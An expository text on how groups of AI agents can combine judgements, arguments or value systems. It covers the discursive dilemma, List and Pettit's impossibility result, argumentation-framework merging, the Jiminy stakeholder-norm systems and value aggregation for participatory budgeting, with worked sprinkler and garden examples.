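Even when every owner has a fixed share of influence, a group still has to decide whether to combine its members' value systems and base its choice on the result, combine their arguments, or count their votes on what to do. These methods can lead to opposite choices, and some leave the group unable to give a reason for its choice.

### The discursive dilemma

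Suppose the three neighbours who share the sprinkler are Ada, Ben and Cleo. Their agents all accept that watering should stop if water is scarce and conservation outranks the garden, and should otherwise continue. Ada's and Ben's agents rank conservation first, while Cleo's ranks the garden first. They also disagree about whether water is scarce, because Ben's agent thinks there is plenty.

| | Water is scarce | Conservation outranks the garden | Watering should stop |
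|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben's agent | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo's agent | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each agent's are consistent. If the agents vote on the decision, the sprinkler keeps running and the group can't explain why. It can't say that there is plenty of water or that the garden comes first, because a majority rejects each claim. If the agents instead vote on the two premises and apply their rule, the group has a clear reason to stop watering, but two of the three agents oppose stopping.

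Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts where several judges decide a case together. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a more extreme version. Three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree if the danger were serious, the guard effective and the loss of pay bearable, but each doubts a different one of these premises. A majority therefore accepts each premise, so a vote on the premises would impose the sacrifice even though all three workers reject it.

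### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit show that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns members' yes-or-no judgements on connected statements into judgements for the group. The statements include at least two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each member's judgements are *complete* (they accept every statement or its denial), *consistent* (they never accept both) and *deductively closed* (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). No rule can guarantee group judgements with the same three properties and also meet these conditions:

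- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of such judgements.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap judgements with each other.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every statement.

The garden example proves this for three agents. Exactly two agents accept each of three statements: water is scarce, conservation comes first, and these two premises are not both true. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that both premises are true, which implies the premises it rejected. List's full proof covers every group of two or more agents.

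The result resembles Arrow's theorem, but it concerns logically connected judgements instead of rankings. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is the most controversial condition. It seems especially strong in the garden example, because people can check a reservoir gauge to find out whether water is scarce, but they have no way to measure whether conservation matters more than the garden.

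### The usual escapes

A group can escape by giving up one of the requirements, and each escape has a cost.

One option is to bring the members' views closer. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the paradox disappears if the members can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Suppose Ben's agent decides that the garden comes first after all. The agents can then line up as Ada's, Cleo's and Ben's, and the majority's judgements match those of Cleo's agent in the middle: water is scarce, but the garden comes first, so watering should continue. The group now has a reason that at least one member holds in full. However, discussion is not guaranteed to produce such a line.

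Reading the reservoir gauge would be simpler. If all three agents accept that water is scarce, each agent's answer about stopping must match its ranking, so the two majorities must match too. If all three accept that water is plentiful, none of them favors stopping.

A group can give one agent the authority to decide, perhaps only when majority judgements conflict. List and Pettit compare this to the directors of a company, whom shareholders can overrule. The other agents' judgements may then have no effect when the agents disagree most.

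The group can *vote only on the premises* and derive its conclusion from them. This gives it a coherent reason, but members first have to agree on which statements are the premises, and one member's premise may be another's conclusion. It also rewards lying about the facts. Cleo's agent wants to keep watering, so it can claim that there is plenty of water. That creates a majority denying the shortage, and the sprinkler runs.

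*The group can require more than a simple majority.* List and Pettit report that a group's judgements on k statements, counting a statement and its denial as one, are always consistent if it accepts only statements supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. The garden example has three statements, so each needs the support of more than two-thirds of the agents, which means all three. The agents don't all agree on any statement in the table, so the group reaches no judgement and needs a default for the sprinkler.

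A group could also accept contradictory judgements, or refuse to draw conclusions from the ones it accepts. List and Pettit reject both options because such judgements could hardly guide action.

### Merging argumentation frameworks

Agents that each have an argumentation framework can combine the frameworks instead. They can pool all their arguments and attacks, keep only the attacks that a majority recognises, or evaluate their own frameworks separately and vote on which arguments to accept.

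Suppose all three agents now want to stop watering. They all see the objection that the lawn will die. One answers that rain is coming, another that the grass is dormant, and the third that Ada can water the worst patches by hand. Each agent's framework contains only that agent's answer.

| Method | Does the group accept stopping? | Does it have an answer to the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | Yes | Yes, three answers |
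| Keep attacks recognised by a majority | No | No, each answer has one supporter |
| Vote on which arguments to accept | Yes | No, although everyone rejects the objection |

Majority voting on attacks preserves some agreement. If every agent recognises an attack, so does the group, and if every agent thinks two arguments are compatible, the group does too. But as the table shows, the group can reject an argument that every agent accepts. Voting can also create a cycle of attacks that no agent recognises. Suppose the possible attacks are X on Y, Y on Z and Z on X, and each of three agents recognises a different two of them. Each agent can work out which arguments to accept, but all three attacks win a majority, and the resulting cycle leaves the group with no argument it can accept.

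Voting on which arguments to accept brings back the discursive dilemma. In the original dispute, the argument for stopping faces two objections, that there is plenty of water and that the garden comes first. A majority rejects each objection, but a majority also rejects the argument for stopping, so the group rejects the argument even though it accepts neither objection to it.

Pooling avoids these problems, but it accepts every argument that any one agent believes, including false ones. An agent could also invent an objection to block a choice it dislikes. Pooling therefore works best when the group can check factual claims before it evaluates the arguments.

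### Jiminy's council of stakeholders

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, apply pooling to a device with several stakeholders. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana and can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders can't debate each case in real time, so each supplies norms in advance and a program builds arguments from them:

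- The parents' norms say that they should deal with bad behaviour themselves, without the police.
- The manufacturer's norms say that the home shouldn't report customers to the police unless the law requires it.
- The law's norms say that a minor's marijuana use is illegal and that the police should hear of illegal behaviour.
- The teenager argues that medical use isn't illegal, but the home has observed that the use is recreational.

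The pooled framework has two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against. A value ranking with legality at the top selects the first. In the proposed explanation, the argument for calling the police stands because the arguments against it fail, and the parents' argument fails because the argument for calling the police stands. This reasoning is circular and could equally support the other extension, so only the ranking decides between them. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given and leave the challenge of how to set it for future work, so a parent would learn that legality came first but not why it should.

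The later version, *The Jiminy Advisor*, does not use a fixed ranking of values or stakeholders. If every stakeholder's norms recommend the same action, such as sounding the alarm when a hospital's sensors detect smoke, the program recommends it without looking for a shared reason. Otherwise it tries up to four ways of resolving the conflict. The paper's example of a conflict involves a smart speaker, made by a company registered in Norway, that overhears evidence of a grave danger to society.

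| Level | What the program does | Result for the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluates each stakeholder's arguments separately | The law's norms require legal compliance, the manufacturer's require collecting data without permission, and the user's require protecting privacy. Each pair conflicts |
| 2 | Pools the arguments | Either protect privacy, or collect data and report the danger |
| 3 | Pools the norms, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders | Three incompatible sets of duties |
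| 4 | Applies rules about which stakeholder has priority in this situation | Comply with the law, including European data-protection rules, and report the danger |

Level 3 can produce arguments that no stakeholder could have built alone. The manufacturer supplies the norm that registration in Norway counts as doing business there, and the law supplies the norm that such businesses must follow the data-protection rules. Together these norms imply that a business registered in Norway must follow those rules, and this new argument adds to the conflict. If the law instead permitted such businesses not to protect privacy, pooling the norms would remove every conflict, and no stakeholder would need priority over the others.

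At level 4, the law has priority over the manufacturer when a device collects data. It has priority over the user when there is a grave danger, and otherwise the user has priority. The user can therefore dispute the decision by disputing the danger, which is more useful than being told that the law always comes first. But the example lists legal compliance and privacy as incompatible, even though the law it applies includes data protection. The user would also need to know which legal duty conflicts with their privacy. The priority rules are again taken as given.

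*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) suggests that Jiminy's use of argumentation may make decisions easier to explain, because arguments show what led to what. This is plausible when a decision depends on a fact or an exception, but when it depends on who has priority, people also need a justification for the priority rule.

### Choosing what to combine

*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), a workshop paper from City, University of London, compares ways to find a common value system. Its main application is participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on public spending. In Paris, 137,622 people took part in 2023, about 6.5% of the population. Combining only the participants' decisions leaves everyone else out, but a value system estimated from a wider survey can be applied to proposals most residents never saw. An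 earlier study by Serramia and co-workers found that using such a system alongside the votes could largely satisfy both participants and non-participants.

This works less well when people understand a value in opposite ways. For example, two residents might both put security first, but one wants more people to carry guns and the other wants gun control. Abia and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same definition, splitting the value into "public security" and "private security", or leaving out values that people interpret too differently. Leaving values out makes the value system incomplete, but it avoids using one word for conflicting interpretations.

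Abia and colleagues also propose a method between combining values and combining decisions, called *minimal decision divergence*. It selects the value system whose preferences among actions differ least from the members' own. It suits problems with few possible actions, because the program has to compare preferences over all of them or over a sample. They have yet to develop and test the method.

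The method would correct the mistake in the choice between a hedge and a fence, where both neighbours wanted the hedge but their combined value system favoured the fence. Neighbour A's value system and neighbour B's both favour the hedge, so either one matches both neighbours' choices. But A's system favours the hedge for privacy and B's for neighbourliness, and the method has no basis for choosing between these explanations, so it can match everyone's decision without identifying a reason they share.

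Residents could instead discuss their values and reach a compromise. Abia and colleagues note that discussion can help people agree on what the terms mean even when they still disagree on the issue, which makes a later vote simpler. But discussion takes time, depends on who turns up, and can push groups towards conformity or extremes. The Delphi method reduces the pressure to conform by having experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again.

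| What the group combines | When it fits | What the group can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Value systems | Many people are affected but can't vote on each choice, and they understand the values similarly | How one ranking led to the choice, though perhaps nobody holds that ranking |
| Arguments | A few parties have conflicting rules, and someone can check the facts | Which objections succeeded and what decided between them |
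| Decisions | The group faces a single choice with few options | The vote, and each member's own reasons |

### Agreement on the action or on the reasons

Suppose the neighbours' agents vote two to one to keep the sprinkler running, and Ada objects. The count alone gives her no reasons to respond to, but if the group also publishes each agent's reasons, she learns that Ben's agent doubts the shortage and Cleo's puts the garden first. She can show Ben's agent the reservoir gauge, and if it changes its mind, the majority will favour turning the sprinkler off. An invented joint reason, such as "the garden comes first", would lead her to argue with Ben's agent about priorities she and it already agree on.

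An auditor's task is harder because the group's choice may not follow from its judgements. Suppose the garden's rules require the group to stop watering whenever it judges that water is scarce and that conservation comes first. If the agents vote only on those two premises, the auditor can trace the group's choice back to its judgements. If they also vote on whether to stop watering, the auditor finds that the group accepted both premises and watered anyway, although no agent reasoned badly. Publishing each agent's reasons explains how this happened but doesn't make the group comply with its rules.

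Agreement on reasons matters most when the next case arises. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the budget has to balance, so keeping both commitments requires those cuts. One member supports all three measures, another wants only the tax cut, and a third only the defence spending. Each member's position is consistent, but majorities support each commitment and oppose the cuts needed to pay for both.

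The party has to revise an earlier decision or overrule its current majority. If it had voted on cuts first and rejected them, then voted to lower taxes, it would have had to refuse the defence spending. Its policy therefore depends on the order in which it votes on the questions. An agent that knew only the party's past decisions would have trouble predicting which of them it would give up.

But shared reasons can make a decision fragile. If the neighbours all stop watering because they expect rain, a dry forecast removes their only reason for stopping. If one expects rain, another thinks the grass is dormant and the third is willing to let the lawn die, the forecast changes only the first neighbour's mind.

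A group making a single, easily reversed choice can reasonably agree on the action alone and publish its members' separate reasons. A group that must justify its choices under a charter, or whose choices guide later ones, has a stronger reason to agree on its premises first. If it does, it should decide in advance what to do in a case like the workers', where the premises lead to something nobody wants.

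### Norms without a common ranking

Agents can often coordinate by agreeing on a norm instead of a ranking. The neighbours might agree never to water before seven in the evening. Ada's agent accepts the norm because less water evaporates, Cleo's because more water reaches the roots, and Ben's because water is cheaper then. A delivery robot that has to cross the lawn at noon can rely on the norm without knowing any of these reasons.

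The reasons matter when the norm doesn't fit the situation. If new seedlings are wilting at noon, Cleo's agent has a reason to make an exception and Ben's may not. Jiminy has a similar limit, because stakeholders have to anticipate ethically sensitive situations when they write their norms. *The Jiminy Advisor* compares this to law, which people amend when new threats arise. According to McKinlay and colleagues, understanding each other's values helps people with different backgrounds and interests cooperate. The neighbours' agents can keep their own rankings as long as each knows enough about the others' to propose an exception they might accept.

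So far, we have learned more from experiments with groups of language models about agreement on verdicts than about agreement on the premises behind them. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's moral debates, models' reasons sometimes moved closer together without the models reaching a common choice. But each model gave an overall verdict with an explanation and didn't vote separately on the premises, so the debates can't show how often majority votes on the premises would contradict the group's verdict.

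An experimenter could test this by having three models vote separately on whether water is scarce, whether conservation comes first and whether watering should stop. The experimenter would first discard cases where a single model contradicts itself, since those aren't examples of the discursive dilemma. A fourth model could then predict what the group would do about filling a pond, after seeing either the group's decision alone, the decision with each model's reasons, or the result of a vote on the premises.
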